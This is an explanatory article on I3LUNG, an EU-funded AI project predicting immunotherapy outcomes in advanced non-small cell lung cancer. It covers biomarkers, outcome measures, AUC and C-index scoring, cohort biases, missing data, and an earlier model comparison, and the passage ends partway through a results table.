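# I3LUNG: an AI tool that predicts immunotherapy outcomes in advanced lung cancer

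## Immunotherapy for advanced lung cancer and why its results are hard to predict

I3LUNG is an international research project that builds artificial intelligence (AI) tools to predict how people with advanced non-small cell lung cancer will fare on immunotherapy. In September 2026, *Nature Medicine* published the results of the project's retrospective phase, a study of 2,396 patients. The models predicted outcomes better than the standard markers oncologists use, and physicians predicted better with the tool than without it, according to *AI tool successfully predicts outcomes of immunotherapy in lung cancer* (2026), a release from UChicago Medicine, the senior author's hospital. The models were less accurate on outside populations, as Yesil noted in *Simple AI beats complex models in lung cancer* (2026).

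### The disease and the drugs

Lung cancer causes more deaths than any other cancer. It killed about 1.8 million people worldwide in 2022, according to *KEYTRUDA® (pembrolizumab) Demonstrates Long-Term Survival Benefit in Certain Patients* (2025), a release from Merck, which makes this immunotherapy drug. About 85% of cases are non-small cell lung cancer (NSCLC). Most of the rest are small cell lung cancer, which grows faster and has its own treatments. Pathologists divide NSCLC into squamous and non-squamous tumours by how the cells look. Some chemotherapy drugs suit only one type, so oncologists reserve pemetrexed, for example, for non-squamous tumours.

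Advanced lung cancer usually means stage IV, when the cancer has spread to other parts of the body. It also includes stage III tumours that cannot be treated with surgery or with radiation and chemotherapy intended to cure. Treatment for advanced disease aims to lengthen life and rarely cures.

Some of these tumours depend on a single altered gene, such as *EGFR* or *ALK*, and patients with such a tumour generally start on a drug that targets that gene. For everyone else, platinum-based chemotherapy was the only first treatment for decades. *Immunotherapy Versus Chemo-Immunotherapy as First-Line Treatment in Metastatic Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* describes how this changed from 2016 onward, when checkpoint inhibitors began to outperform chemotherapy in trials of previously untreated patients.

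Checkpoint inhibitors act on the immune system, not on the tumour. T cells, the immune cells that kill infected or abnormal cells, carry a surface receptor called PD-1. When a protein called PD-L1 on another cell binds to PD-1, the T cell becomes less active. This limits the damage an immune attack does to healthy tissue, but many tumours also carry PD-L1, and T cells that reach them may stop attacking. The drugs are antibodies that block this binding. Pembrolizumab, nivolumab and cemiplimab attach to PD-1, while atezolizumab and durvalumab attach to PD-L1. Ipilimumab blocks CTLA-4, which also restrains T cells, and oncologists sometimes combine it with nivolumab.

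The drug can therefore help only if the patient has T cells that can recognise the tumour, those cells can reach it, and PD-1 is what holds them back. Results are hard to predict because any of these conditions may fail, and routine tests give only indirect evidence about them.

Immunotherapy can also trigger immune reactions against healthy tissue. These can affect any organ at any time during or after treatment, and a few are fatal. In a Chinese trial covered in The ASCO Post's *Ivonescimab Significantly Improves Overall Survival vs Pembrolizumab in PD-L1–Positive Advanced NSCLC* (2026), about a third of the patients on pembrolizumab had an immune-related side effect, and 21.6% had a serious side effect of treatment. Patients face these risks even if the drug can't help them.

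### Immunotherapy alone, or with chemotherapy

At diagnosis, doctors usually have to decide whether to give a checkpoint inhibitor alone or with chemotherapy. Chemotherapy attacks dividing cells directly, so it can control a tumour while an immune response builds, but it adds toxicity. Doctors use the tumour proportion score to guide this decision. The score is the percentage of living tumour cells whose surface stains for PD-L1, which a pathologist estimates from a biopsy.

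The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) keeps a guideline for patients without a targetable gene alteration and revises it as randomised trials report. Its version of February 2026, *Therapy for Stage IV Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Without Driver Alterations* (2026), took in six new trials. The recommendations, as set out in MDCalc's *Therapy for Stage IV Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Without Driver Alterations*, turn on two cut-offs:

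- **50% or more:** clinicians should offer pembrolizumab, cemiplimab or atezolizumab alone. They may add chemotherapy, but that recommendation is weaker.
- **1% to 49%:** clinicians should offer a checkpoint inhibitor with chemotherapy. Pembrolizumab alone is for patients who cannot have the combination or do not want it.
- **Below 1%, or unknown:** the combinations remain, on a conditional recommendation, and a single checkpoint inhibitor by itself drops off the list.

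Nivolumab with ipilimumab, two checkpoint inhibitors without chemotherapy, is a further option in every band.

*Unraveling the molecular-pathological characteristics and cellular complexity of the tumor immune microenvironment* reports that the European Medicines Agency approved first-line immunotherapy alone for patients with PD-L1 expression of 50% or more, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also approved pembrolizumab alone from 1%. The 50% threshold matches the entry rule of the KEYNOTE-024 trial rather than a change in biology at that level, and the 1% threshold matches the entry rule of KEYNOTE-042.

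Even when PD-L1 is above 50%, it is unsettled whether patients should receive immunotherapy alone or with chemotherapy. *Chemoimmunotherapy vs Immunotherapy Monotherapy Receipt in Advanced Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Ahluwalia and Parikh, 2025) cites pooled FDA analyses in which both options had similar outcomes, and guidelines that prefer one over the other only in particular situations, such as a heavy tumour burden or advanced age. A French group compared the two directly in a randomised trial, PERSEE, because some cancers progress early on pembrolizumab alone and chemotherapy might prevent this, according to My Cancer Genome's *PEmbRolizumab verSus chEmotherapy and pEmbrolizumab in Non-small-cell Lung Cancers*. The European Society for Medical Oncology's *Adding chemotherapy to pembrolizumab leads to progression-free survival benefit in NSCLC* reports that the combination lengthened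 the time before the cancer grew or the patient died. Some of the patients, all of whom had high PD-L1, would presumably have done as well without chemotherapy, but the average result doesn't show which ones.

The drugs are changing too. Ivonescimab is an antibody that blocks both PD-1 and VEGF, a protein that promotes the growth of blood vessels. In the Chinese trial mentioned above, median survival was 30.8 months on ivonescimab and 22.6 months on pembrolizumab. By December 2026, ivonescimab had also become the first drug to beat pembrolizumab on progression-free survival in a global study, as Babu reported in *Summit's Ivonescimab Tops Keytruda on PFS* (2026). Its effect on overall survival in that study was still unresolved. A model trained on patients who took the older drugs would need to be tested again on patients who take ivonescimab.

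### What counts as a good outcome

"Benefit" can mean several things, and a model has to predict one of them in particular.

Two of the common measures, *objective response* and *disease control*, come from scans. Before treatment, radiologists add up the diameters of a few chosen tumours on a CT scan, and they repeat this on later scans. Under the standard criteria, known as RECIST, a complete response means that the tumours have disappeared, and a partial response means that the sum has shrunk by at least 30%. Growth of at least 20% from the smallest sum on record, or any new tumour, is progression. Anything in between is stable disease. An objective response is a complete or partial response, and disease control also includes stable disease. A patient whose tumours shrink from 100 mm to 65 mm in total has an objective response, while shrinkage to 85 mm counts only as disease control.

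The other two measures are lengths of time, which *Monotherapy With Immune Checkpoint Blockade Improves Survival Outcomes*, a study of Swedish patients, defines in the usual way. *Overall survival* runs from the first treatment to death from any cause, and *progression-free survival* runs from the first treatment to progression or death, whichever comes first. Randomised trials generally measure both from randomisation instead. Overall survival is more objective because the date of death isn't disputed, but it takes years to collect and is affected by later treatments. Progression-free survival can be measured sooner, but it depends partly on how often the hospital scans patients.

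Both are hard to measure in patients who are still alive when data collection ends or who have moved away. Researchers know only that these patients survived at least until the last contact. They "censor" each patient at that date, counting the patient as a survivor up to then and leaving the patient out of the calculation afterwards.

Many prediction models treat survival as a yes-or-no classification problem, such as whether a patient will be alive at 24 months, instead of predicting survival time. This groups a patient who dies at 23 months with one who dies in the first month rather than with one who dies at 25. If a patient was last seen alive at ten months, the outcome at 24 months is unknown, so researchers must either leave such patients out, which can bias the sample, or use a method that allows for partial follow-up. The cut-off also affects which patients the model learns to identify.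 A six-month cut-off singles out people who die early, often because they were very ill at the start, while a 24-month cut-off singles out long survivors. UChicago Medicine says the I3LUNG models predict treatment response and survival but gives no cut-offs.

### How often PD-L1 misleads

Patients with high PD-L1 are more likely to respond to immunotherapy, but most still don't respond. *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor‐Based Therapy as the First‐Line Treatment* lists four trials that compared a checkpoint inhibitor alone with chemotherapy. Guidelines call for a PD-L1 score of 50% or more when a checkpoint inhibitor is used alone. Objective response rates were 38.3% to 44.8% on immunotherapy and 20% to 32% on chemotherapy, so between 55% and 62% of the patients on immunotherapy had no objective response. Some of them had stable disease and may have benefited from that. Median progression-free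 survival in the four trials ranged from 7.1 to 10.3 months, so about half of these selected patients had died or seen their cancer grow within eleven months of starting treatment.

The marker can also miss patients who benefit from immunotherapy. KEYNOTE-001, an early trial of pembrolizumab, enrolled patients with any PD-L1 level, and 54 of its 550 patients later entered a long-term follow-up study. Only 25 of those 54 had a score of 50% or more, so a rule limiting the drug to high scorers would have excluded over half of them.

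PD-L1 is a weak predictor because a biopsy samples only a small piece of one tumour, and levels differ between sites in the same patient and change over time. A positive stain also doesn't show whether T cells can recognise the cancer. Prelaj, Ganzinelli and colleagues (2023) introduced I3LUNG in *The EU-funded I 3 LUNG Project*. They argued that the immune system, tumour and patient interact in ways too complex for any single marker to predict well, and gave this as the reason for using AI.

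The same paper put the share of patients who get a long-term benefit from immunotherapy at 30% to 50%, while the 2026 release puts it at 20% to 30%. Garassino is the last author of the paper and the senior author of the study behind the release. The figures probably differ because "long-term benefit", which neither text defines, has no fixed meaning. The drugs are unlikely to have become less effective in three years. Merck's follow-up of its pembrolizumab trials illustrates how much the figure can vary.

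| Trial | Earlier treatment | PD-L1 score | Years of follow-up | Alive, pembrolizumab | Alive, chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEYNOTE-024 | None | 50% or more | 8 | 24.3% | 12.8% |
| KEYNOTE-042 | None | 50% or more | 8 | 16.6% | 6.8% |
| KEYNOTE-042 | None | 1% or more | 8 | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| KEYNOTE-010 | Chemotherapy | 50% or more | 10 | 15.5% | 2.7% |
| KEYNOTE-010 | Chemotherapy | 1% or more | 10 | 9.3% | 1.9% |

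The share of patients who benefit depends at least as much on when it is measured as on which patients are included. In KEYNOTE-042, among all patients with a score of 1% or more, 25.3% of those on pembrolizumab were alive at three years, as reported in CGTLive's *Frontline Pembrolizumab Maintains Survival Benefit Over Chemo in PD-L1+ NSCLC*. At eight years it was 12.0%. Counting tumour shrinkage as benefit gives a higher number again. *Chemokine Receptors in Peripheral Blood Mononuclear Cells as Predictive Biomarkers* gives response rates to checkpoint inhibitors of 15% to 50%. Both published ranges are therefore defensible, but they measure different things. The last column of the table also shows that some patients who started on chemotherapy lived for eight or ten years, so long survival on immunotherapy is not always due to the immunotherapy.

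### The other standard markers

Yesil lists the five markers that the I3LUNG team compared with its models. Only PD-L1 directly measures the tumour's relation to the immune system. The others reflect the patient's general condition, and all of them are inexpensive.

**ECOG performance status** is a doctor's grade of how well a patient manages daily life, on a scale from the Eastern Cooperative Oncology Group. At grade 0 patients are fully active, and at grade 1 they can do everything except strenuous activity. At grade 2 they look after themselves but cannot work, at grade 3 they spend more than half of their waking hours in a bed or chair, and at grade 4 they are completely disabled. Grade 5 is death. A poor grade usually reflects extensive cancer or other serious illness, and a frail patient may not live long enough for an immune response to develop. Because the grade is a judgement, two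 doctors can grade the same patient differently.

**The neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio** comes from an ordinary blood count. Neutrophils are white cells that multiply during inflammation, including inflammation caused by tumours, and some of them suppress T cells. Lymphocytes include T cells. A patient with 6.0 billion neutrophils and 1.5 billion lymphocytes per litre of blood has a ratio of 4. A high ratio suggests much inflammation and few of the T cells that the drugs depend on. But infections also raise the ratio, as do steroids, which many patients with lung cancer take.

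**Lactate dehydrogenase (LDH)** is an enzyme found in nearly all cells, which release it into the blood when they are damaged or die. Large, fast-growing tumours tend to raise blood LDH, but liver disease and the breakdown of red blood cells also raise it. A high level is therefore a warning sign that doesn't identify its cause.

**The Lung Immune Prognostic Index (LIPI)** joins two blood measurements in one score. The first is a variant of the ratio above, the *derived* neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio, which needs only the neutrophil count and the total white cell count:

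derived ratio = neutrophils ÷ (all white cells − neutrophils)

A patient gets one point if this ratio is above 3 and one point if LDH is above the laboratory's upper limit of normal. Patients with no points are in the good group, those with one point are in the intermediate group, and those with two are in the poor group. For example, a patient with 9.0 billion white cells per litre, including 7.0 billion neutrophils, has a derived ratio of 7.0 ÷ (9.0 − 7.0), or 3.5, and gets one point. If LDH is also raised, the patient is in the poor group.

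### How to score a prediction

A predictive model gives each patient a score, such as an estimated chance of response. Researchers usually measure its quality by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above a randomly chosen patient who does not.

Suppose three patients responded to treatment and two did not. The model gave the responders scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the non-responders 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each responder with each non-responder makes six pairs. The responder has the higher score in every pair except the one that matches 0.4 with 0.5, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. UChicago Medicine calls values between 0.8 and 0.9 "excellent", which is a common rule of thumb.

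An AUC of 0.83 describes how well the scores rank patients, not the percentage of patients who got a correct prediction. Because it depends only on the order of the scores, it does not show whether they are accurate as probabilities. If every score in the example were halved, the AUC would still be 0.83, but a patient with a predicted 90% chance of response would now have a predicted 45% chance.

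AUC can also be calculated for a single marker such as PD-L1 or LDH, because its values rank patients too. This allows a model to be compared with a blood test. Tied pairs count as half correct. LIPI has only three groups, so many pairs tie, which pulls its AUC towards 0.5. Part of a model's advantage over such a score may come from its finer scale.

To act on a score, a doctor needs a threshold above which to expect a response. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the outcome whom the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of patients without it whom the test does not flag. In the example, a threshold of 0.6 flags two of the three responders (sensitivity 67%) and neither of the two non-responders (specificity 100%). A threshold of 0.3 flags all three responders but also one of the non-responders, so sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to 50%. The choice of threshold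 depends on whether it is worse to withhold a drug that would have worked or to give one that will not. The AUC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, so it does not show which one to use.

Researchers score predictions of survival time with the concordance index, or C-index, which is the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. A pair is comparable if it is known which patient lived longer, but this can be unknown when a patient's data are censored, meaning that follow-up ended before the patient died. Suppose one patient died at 8 months, another died at 20 months, and a third was alive at 12 months and then lost contact with the hospital. The first patient had the shortest survival and so forms a comparable pair with each of the others. The second and third patients are not comparable, because nobody knows whether the third lived past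 20 months. If the model gave the third patient the highest risk and the second the lowest, it ordered one of the two comparable pairs correctly. Its C-index is 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

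## The patients, hospitals and data behind the study

The I3LUNG models were trained on patient records from six cancer centres, so their predictions depend on which patients those centres treated and how, and on which records the centres kept.

### The project and its partners

I3LUNG's leader is Arsela Prelaj, an oncologist at the Istituto Nazionale dei Tumori, the national cancer institute in Milan. Marina Garassino, the senior author of the 2026 paper, is a lung cancer specialist at the University of Chicago. The consortium has 16 partners from 10 countries, according to one of them, the Vall d'Hebron Institute of Oncology in Barcelona (VHIO, 2025).

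Six partners treat patients and supply the patients' data. They are the Milan institute, VHIO, LungenClinic Grosshansdorf in Germany, the Metropolitan Hospital in Athens, Shaare Zedek Medical Center in Jerusalem and the University of Chicago. The other ten partners include universities, companies and a patient organisation. The Politecnico di Milano and its spin-off company ML Cube are responsible for the data platform, as Banga reported in *I³lung* when the project began. The European Institute of Oncology studies the tool's psychological effects on patients and doctors. The budget is €10 million over five years, from June 2022 to May 2027 according to IHE, the Swedish health economics institute in the consortium.

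The European Union funds I3LUNG through its Horizon Europe programme, although UChicago Medicine and VHIO name the predecessor, Horizon 2020, which ran from 2014 to 2020. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, lists I3LUNG under a 2021 Horizon Europe health call. A conference abstract from the team, *Digital pathology predicts PD-L1 expression in metastatic NSCLC patients treated with immunotherapy* (Prelaj, Sacco and colleagues, 2024), also gives the grant as Horizon Europe, number 101057695. The mistake may have started with the team's project paper (Prelaj, Ganzinelli and colleagues, 2023), which names Horizon 2020 in its abstract and Horizon Europe in its funding note.

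### Two phases, two groups of patients

The team registered the study in September 2022 as NCT05537922. The registered plan, which the US National Cancer Institute reproduces, has two phases. In the first, the researchers use existing records from about 2,000 patients to build the "R-Model" (R for retrospective), which goes into the first version of a decision-support program for physicians. In the second, the centres recruit about 200 new patients and collect much more biological data from each to build a "P-Model" for the final version. The 2026 paper covers only the first phase. UChicago Medicine now puts the second phase at more than 2,000 patients, ten times the registered number.

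The registered plan describes the second phase as a validation of the first, but building a new model is different from testing an old one. To test the R-Model, the researchers would have to apply it unchanged to new patients and compare its predictions with their outcomes. If they also used those patients to build the P-Model, they would need another group to test that model, and the plan doesn't include one.

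The two groups also differ in who could join. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *I3LUNG* and Syfrah (2022), two websites that copy registry records, give the entry rules. Everyone had to be an adult with stage IIIB, IIIC or IV disease and an ECOG grade of 2 or better. The other rules were looser for the retrospective group:

| | Retrospective group | Prospective group |
|---|---|---|
| Planned size | About 2,000 | About 200 |
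| Centres | All six | Five, without Chicago |
| Immunotherapy | At any point in treatment | As the first treatment |
| Targetable gene alteration | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Stored tumour tissue | Not required | At least one block |
| Model | R-Model | P-Model |

The eligibility rules for the retrospective group also allowed durvalumab as maintenance therapy. Patients usually receive this after radiation and chemotherapy for stage III disease, when the aim is still to cure them, so they tend to live much longer than people with stage IV cancer. It is not known how many of the 2,396 patients were in this group.

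The main registered outcome is tumour response at eight weeks, when patients have their first scan. The secondary outcomes are progression-free and overall survival, tracked for up to ten years. Some tumours respond to immunotherapy only after several months, so patients with these tumours would count as non-responders. It is not known whether the 2026 paper kept this definition.

### Learning from existing records

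A retrospective study begins after patients have been treated, and usually after the outcome has occurred. Researchers use records that hospitals made for the patients' care. "Real-world" data come from ordinary care rather than an experiment with fixed rules about who receives which treatment. UChicago Medicine calls I3LUNG a trial, but the registry classifies it as observational, meaning the researchers didn't assign treatments.

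This approach avoids the many years it would take to recruit 2,000 new patients and wait for their outcomes. It can also include frail people, whom drug trials tend to exclude but oncologists still have to treat. The KEYNOTE trials of pembrolizumab, for example, took patients with ECOG grades of 0 or 1, while I3LUNG also accepted grade 2.

It is less clear how much of the I3LUNG cohort is real-world in this sense. Yesil describes it that way, but a progress report to the European Commission, CORDIS's *Integrative science, Intelligent data platform for Individualized LUNG cancer care with Immunotherapy*, says the data come from people in past clinical trials at the centres or in the new prospective study. The cohort probably contains both trial and real-world patients. Banga gave the treatment years as 2012 to 2021, but no regulator had approved a checkpoint inhibitor for lung cancer before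 2015, so anyone in the cohort who took one earlier almost certainly did so in a trial or an early-access scheme.

#### Physicians chose the treatments

Oncologists choose treatments partly by how ill the patient is, which can make a good treatment look bad. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a lot of cancer and 100 with little. Adding chemotherapy to immunotherapy raises the response rate from 20% to 30% in the first group and from 50% to 60% in the second. Physicians worry about rapid growth, so they give the combination to 80 of the sicker patients and only 20 of the others, and the rest get immunotherapy alone. The overall response rate is then 36% with the combination and 44% with immunotherapy alone, even though the combination works better in both groups.

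| | Combination | Immunotherapy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with much cancer | 24 of 80 respond (30%) | 4 of 20 respond (20%) |
| Patients with little cancer | 12 of 20 respond (60%) | 40 of 80 respond (50%) |
| All patients | 36 of 100 respond (36%) | 44 of 100 respond (44%) |

The combination is better for both groups but looks worse overall. A model can correct for this if its data include how much cancer each patient has. But physicians also act on things that nobody records in a usable form, such as how quickly a patient has declined since the last visit, and a model cannot correct for those.

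The same problem affects the comparison between the models and PD-L1. Physicians tend to add chemotherapy when PD-L1 is low, which raises the response rate in those patients and narrows the gap with high-PD-L1 patients. PD-L1 would therefore look like a weaker marker in these records than in patients who all took the same drugs. This could explain part of the models' lead over PD-L1, but how much is unknown without separate results for each treatment.

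#### Different years and different stages of treatment

Around 2015, patients in ordinary care received checkpoint inhibitors only after chemotherapy had failed. By 2021, most received them as their first treatment, often with chemotherapy. The year of treatment therefore correlates with the type of treatment, the length of follow-up and the likelihood of PD-L1 testing. A model may learn patterns from 2016 that no longer hold.

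Prelaj, Sacco and colleagues confirm that the retrospective cohort includes both patients who had immunotherapy as their first treatment and patients who had it after other treatment. The second group's cancer had already resisted at least one treatment, and such patients do worse on average. The registry rules allowed any line of treatment, but Banga described the retrospective patients as people who had immunotherapy first.

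Mixing first-line and later-line patients can make a model look more useful than it is. Suppose 50 of 100 first-line patients respond, and 20 of 100 later-line patients do. A model that uses only the line of treatment, giving all first-line patients one score and all later-line patients a lower one, would have an AUC of 0.66 across all 200 patients. Among the first-line patients alone, its AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing. An oncologist choosing a first treatment already knows the line of treatment, so the AUC among first-line patients is the one that matters. An I3LUNG model would use much more information, but its AUC for the whole cohort could still be partly inflated in the same way. Including patients with a targetable gene alteration could add to this, since they often respond poorly to immunotherapy.

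#### Patients who had already died

The registered plan covered patients who had died and could not consent. For their records, the researchers would seek approval from what Syfrah calls the "Privacy Guarantee", probably a literal translation of the name of Italy's data protection authority, the *Garante*. If the study had required a signed form from every patient, its sample would have consisted of survivors, and a model would have learned very little about early death. The plan did exclude patients whose records lacked minimal information about their treatment. Such gaps may be more common among people who moved between hospitals or died soon after starting treatment.

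### The four kinds of data

Prelaj told the Italian news site Tgcom24 that the data consist of clinical information, routine laboratory results, CT scans, digital pathology and genomic data (*L'IA previene esito dell'immunoterapia per il cancro ai polmoni*, 2026).

Clinical and blood data are the easiest to collect. Almost any hospital that gives immunotherapy records the patient's age, cancer stage and general condition, and orders a blood count before treatment. But only some hospitals routinely measure LDH, so these data still have gaps. The exact list of variables in the 2026 models is not known.

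Nearly every patient also has a CT scan before starting treatment, but the scan may be at another hospital, and centres use different scanners and settings. The registered plan included PET scans, which show how actively tissue takes up sugar, but Prelaj's list does not include them.

Digital pathology starts with the glass slides that pathologists use to diagnose the cancer. Each slide holds a thin, stained slice of the tumour, which a scanner turns into a very large image. A centre can contribute these images only if it still has the slides and access to a scanner.

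Genomic data describe alterations in the tumour's DNA. They require enough tissue for sequencing, and the number of genes a hospital tests depends on the year, the country and who pays. In the prospective phase, VHIO is in charge of sequencing tumour samples from all the centres, so the results should be comparable. Genomic data from earlier years would come from whatever tests each hospital had ordered.

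The prospective patients provide data that hospitals rarely keep, including gut bacteria samples and cough recordings made through a phone app. According to the CORDIS progress report, the partners can access the project's data through a shared platform called METALUNG, which was running by November 2023.

### Few patients have every kind of data

Not every patient can have had a complete set of data, although UChicago Medicine writes that the team brought together clinical, imaging, pathology and genomic data "from each patient". Prelaj, Sacco and colleagues, who studied whether a model could estimate PD-L1 from slides, reported that the retrospective cohort had 2,188 patients in September 2024, and that only 474 of them (22%) had both a usable digital slide and a PD-L1 result. One of the six centres could not supply any slides. The cohort later grew by 208 patients, and the team may also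 have found more of the missing data, but the number of patients with all four kinds of data in the 2026 study is not known.

The number of patients with complete data falls quickly when a study needs several types of data from each one. If 80% of patients had a usable scan, 50% a slide and 40% genomic data, and the availability of each was independent of the others, only 16% would have all three. In a cohort of 2,396, that is 383 people. A neural network that reads images has so many adjustable values that it can easily fit quirks of a sample this small.

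Slides are unlikely to be missing purely by chance, so the patients who have them may not represent the whole cohort, which would be a worse problem than a small sample. A patient who had surgery leaves a large piece of tumour in the hospital's archive, whereas someone too ill for anything but a needle biopsy may leave only a few cells, which the first tests use up. Fitter patients may also have more genomic tests, because their doctors are considering them for trials.

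Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose half of 600 fit patients respond to treatment, as do a fifth of 400 frail patients. Overall, 380 of the 1,000 respond, or 38%. If 40% of the fit patients but only 10% of the frail ones have a usable slide, the patients with slides include 240 fit people and 40 frail people. Of these 280, 128 respond, or 46%. A model trained only on them may overestimate the response rate in the whole population. It also has only 40 frail patients to learn from, although a wrong prediction may do the most harm to frail patients.

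The only details on the smaller I3LUNG group are its PD-L1 levels. Of the 474 patients, 169 had a score of 50% or more, 152 scored between 1% and 49%, and 153 scored below 1%, so the group wasn't limited to high scorers. Prelaj and colleagues did not compare the 474 with the other 1,714 patients on age, general condition or survival. Those comparisons would better show whether the group was typical.

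Researchers can keep patients with incomplete records by filling in the missing values. Replacing a missing blood result such as LDH with the average, or with an estimate from the patient's other results, works reasonably well, but the same approach works very poorly for a tissue slide. Researchers can instead mark the value as missing in the model's input, but the model may then learn from the fact that it is missing. If one hospital orders LDH only for patients who look very ill, a missing result there is a good sign, and a model that learns this will make mistakes at a hospital that orders the test for everyone. How the I3LUNG team handled missing values is not known.

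Missing data also make it harder to compare simple and complex models. Every patient can have a prediction from clinical and blood data, but a model that needs slides can be tested fairly only on patients who have them. If those patients are fitter, or come from five hospitals instead of six, a difference in AUC may be due to the patients rather than the slides. Researchers can rule this out only by testing both models on the same patients. UChicago Medicine reports a higher AUC for the model with scans and slides than for the clinical and blood model, but does not say how many patients were used to calculate either figure.

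## How a model predicts outcomes from clinical facts and blood tests

A model that needs only clinical facts and blood tests is the easiest to build and use. The university's release on the 2026 study does not describe how the I3LUNG team built its clinical and blood model, but in 2023 the Milan group published a full account, with code, of an earlier model of this kind. The earlier model used data from a fifth as many patients, all from one hospital, and its inputs and algorithm may differ from those of the 2026 model.

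The 480 patients had stage IV or recurrent NSCLC and started a checkpoint inhibitor at the Istituto Nazionale dei Tumori between January 2015 and June 2021. The inhibitor was given alone to 407 patients and with chemotherapy to 73. It was the first treatment for 247 patients, and the other 233 had already had another treatment. The researchers trained a separate model for each of six yes-or-no outcomes: objective response, disease control, survival to 6 months, survival to 24 months, 3 months without progression, and 3 months without treatment failure.

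### From patient records to model inputs

The final model has 27 inputs. Five describe the patient: age, sex, smoking, body mass index and ECOG grade. Six record whether the cancer has spread to particular sites, such as the liver or brain. Six come from blood tests: LDH, four white-cell counts and the neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio (NLR). The rest cover the stage of the cancer, earlier surgery and radiotherapy, the line of treatment, whether the patient also had chemotherapy, the tumour type and PD-L1.

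To make this list, the researchers removed any variable that a doctor could not know before treatment started. The number of immunotherapy doses, for example, would seem to predict survival very well, but only because patients have to be alive to keep receiving them. The researchers also removed duplicates and any variable missing for more than 25% of patients. When two variables had a correlation above 0.8, they kept only one.

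The researchers set aside 48 patients as a test set and used the other 432 for training. They then filled gaps in the data with a method called iterative imputation. If some patients have no LDH result, for example, the method uses the patients who have one to fit an equation that estimates LDH from the other inputs. It fills the gaps in each incomplete input this way, then repeats the process with the updated data. The researchers fitted the equations on the training patients only and then applied them to both groups. Including the test patients in the fitting would have leaked information about them into the training data.

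PD-L1 only just passed the 25% rule. The published patient table gives a level for 364 of the 480 patients, so the level was apparently missing for the other 116 (24%). Blood counts and cancer stage don't predict PD-L1 well, so the estimated levels for these patients were probably not much better than an average. The model also received PD-L1 in three bands (below 1%, 1% to 49%, and 50% or more), so it couldn't distinguish a score of 50% from one of 95%.

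Rescaling then made every continuous input run from 0 to 1. The youngest patient was 27 and the oldest 89, so a 58-year-old gets (58 − 27) ÷ (89 − 27), or 0.5. Without rescaling, inputs with large values, such as LDH, could dominate methods that add or compare inputs directly. Decision trees don't need this step because they use only the order of the values.

Two outcomes, objective response and 24-month survival, were heavily unbalanced. If only 20 of 100 patients respond, a model that predicts "no response" for everyone is right 80% of the time but useless. The researchers therefore gave more weight to patients in the rarer group. With a weight of 4, a mistake about one responder counts as much in training as mistakes about four non-responders. This makes the model less likely to miss responders, but it also inflates the predicted probabilities of response. Someone would have to correct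 these before telling a patient "you have a 40% chance". Even with the weights, the researchers judged their results for these two outcomes unsatisfactory.

Most algorithms also have settings that the researcher must choose, such as the number of trees. The group chose CatBoost's settings by *ten-fold cross-validation*. They divided the 432 training patients into ten parts, trained a model on nine and scored it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had scored a model on each part. They did this for every combination of settings on a list and kept the combination with the best average score. They did not use the 48 test patients to choose the settings.

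### Logistic regression

The group compared five methods, and the oldest of them is logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The x's are the patient's inputs, the b's are the weights, and e is about 2.718. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the total rises and 0% as it falls. Training finds the weights that make the outcomes of the training patients as likely as possible.

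Take an invented model for the chance of dying within six months, with unscaled inputs to keep the numbers readable:

z = −2 + 0.2 × NLR + 0.8 × ECOG grade

A patient with an NLR of 5 and an ECOG grade of 1 has a total of −2 + 1 + 0.8 = −0.2 and a 45% chance of dying within six months. If the NLR were 10, the total would be 0.8 and the chance 69%.

Such a model is easy to interpret because each weight shows how much its input adds to the total. But a rise in NLR from 2 to 4 adds as much as a rise from 12 to 14, and it adds the same amount for a fit patient as for a frail one. If a high NLR were dangerous only in frail patients, logistic regression could not capture this unless a researcher added an input that combined NLR and frailty.

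### Boosted trees

A decision tree can represent such patterns. It sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether NLR is above 5 and then whether the ECOG grade is above 1, and gives every patient in the same final group the same prediction. A single tree's predictions are crude, so *gradient boosting* adds up the predictions of many small trees, each of which corrects some of the earlier trees' error.

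Suppose 40 of 100 patients died within six months. The starting prediction is 40% for everyone. The first tree splits the patients at an NLR of 5. Of the 40 patients above 5, 28 died (70%), so the prediction was 30 points too low for them on average. Of the 60 below 5, 12 died (20%), so it was 20 points too high. The algorithm corrects only a fraction of each error. If it corrects a tenth, the predictions become 43% and 38%. It then fits another tree to the remaining errors, perhaps splitting the patients by LDH, and repeats this for hundreds of trees. The small corrections keep any one tree from having too much influence. For yes-or-no outcomes, the software applies the corrections to the total z and converts it into a probability at the end, as in logistic regression.

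The Milan group used CatBoost, a boosting program from the Russian technology company Yandex. In *CatBoost*, Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017) identified a flaw in earlier boosting programs. These programs calculate each patient's remaining error with a model that has already learned from that patient's outcome. The error therefore looks smaller than it would for a new patient, and later trees learn from these understated errors. CatBoost can avoid the problem by putting the patients in a random order and calculating each one's error with a model trained only on patients earlier in the order. In a simple two-input case, Prokhorenkova and colleagues proved that the old method produces a bias proportional to 1 ÷ (n − 1), where n is the number of training examples. The flaw therefore matters most in small data sets, which are common in medicine.

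### Simple and complex models came close

The other three methods were a neural network, which passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums; a random forest, which averages many separately grown trees; and a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between two groups of patients. These are the results for the 48 test patients:

| Method | Six-month survival: AUC | Six-month survival: accuracy | Disease control: AUC | Disease control: accuracy |
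|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
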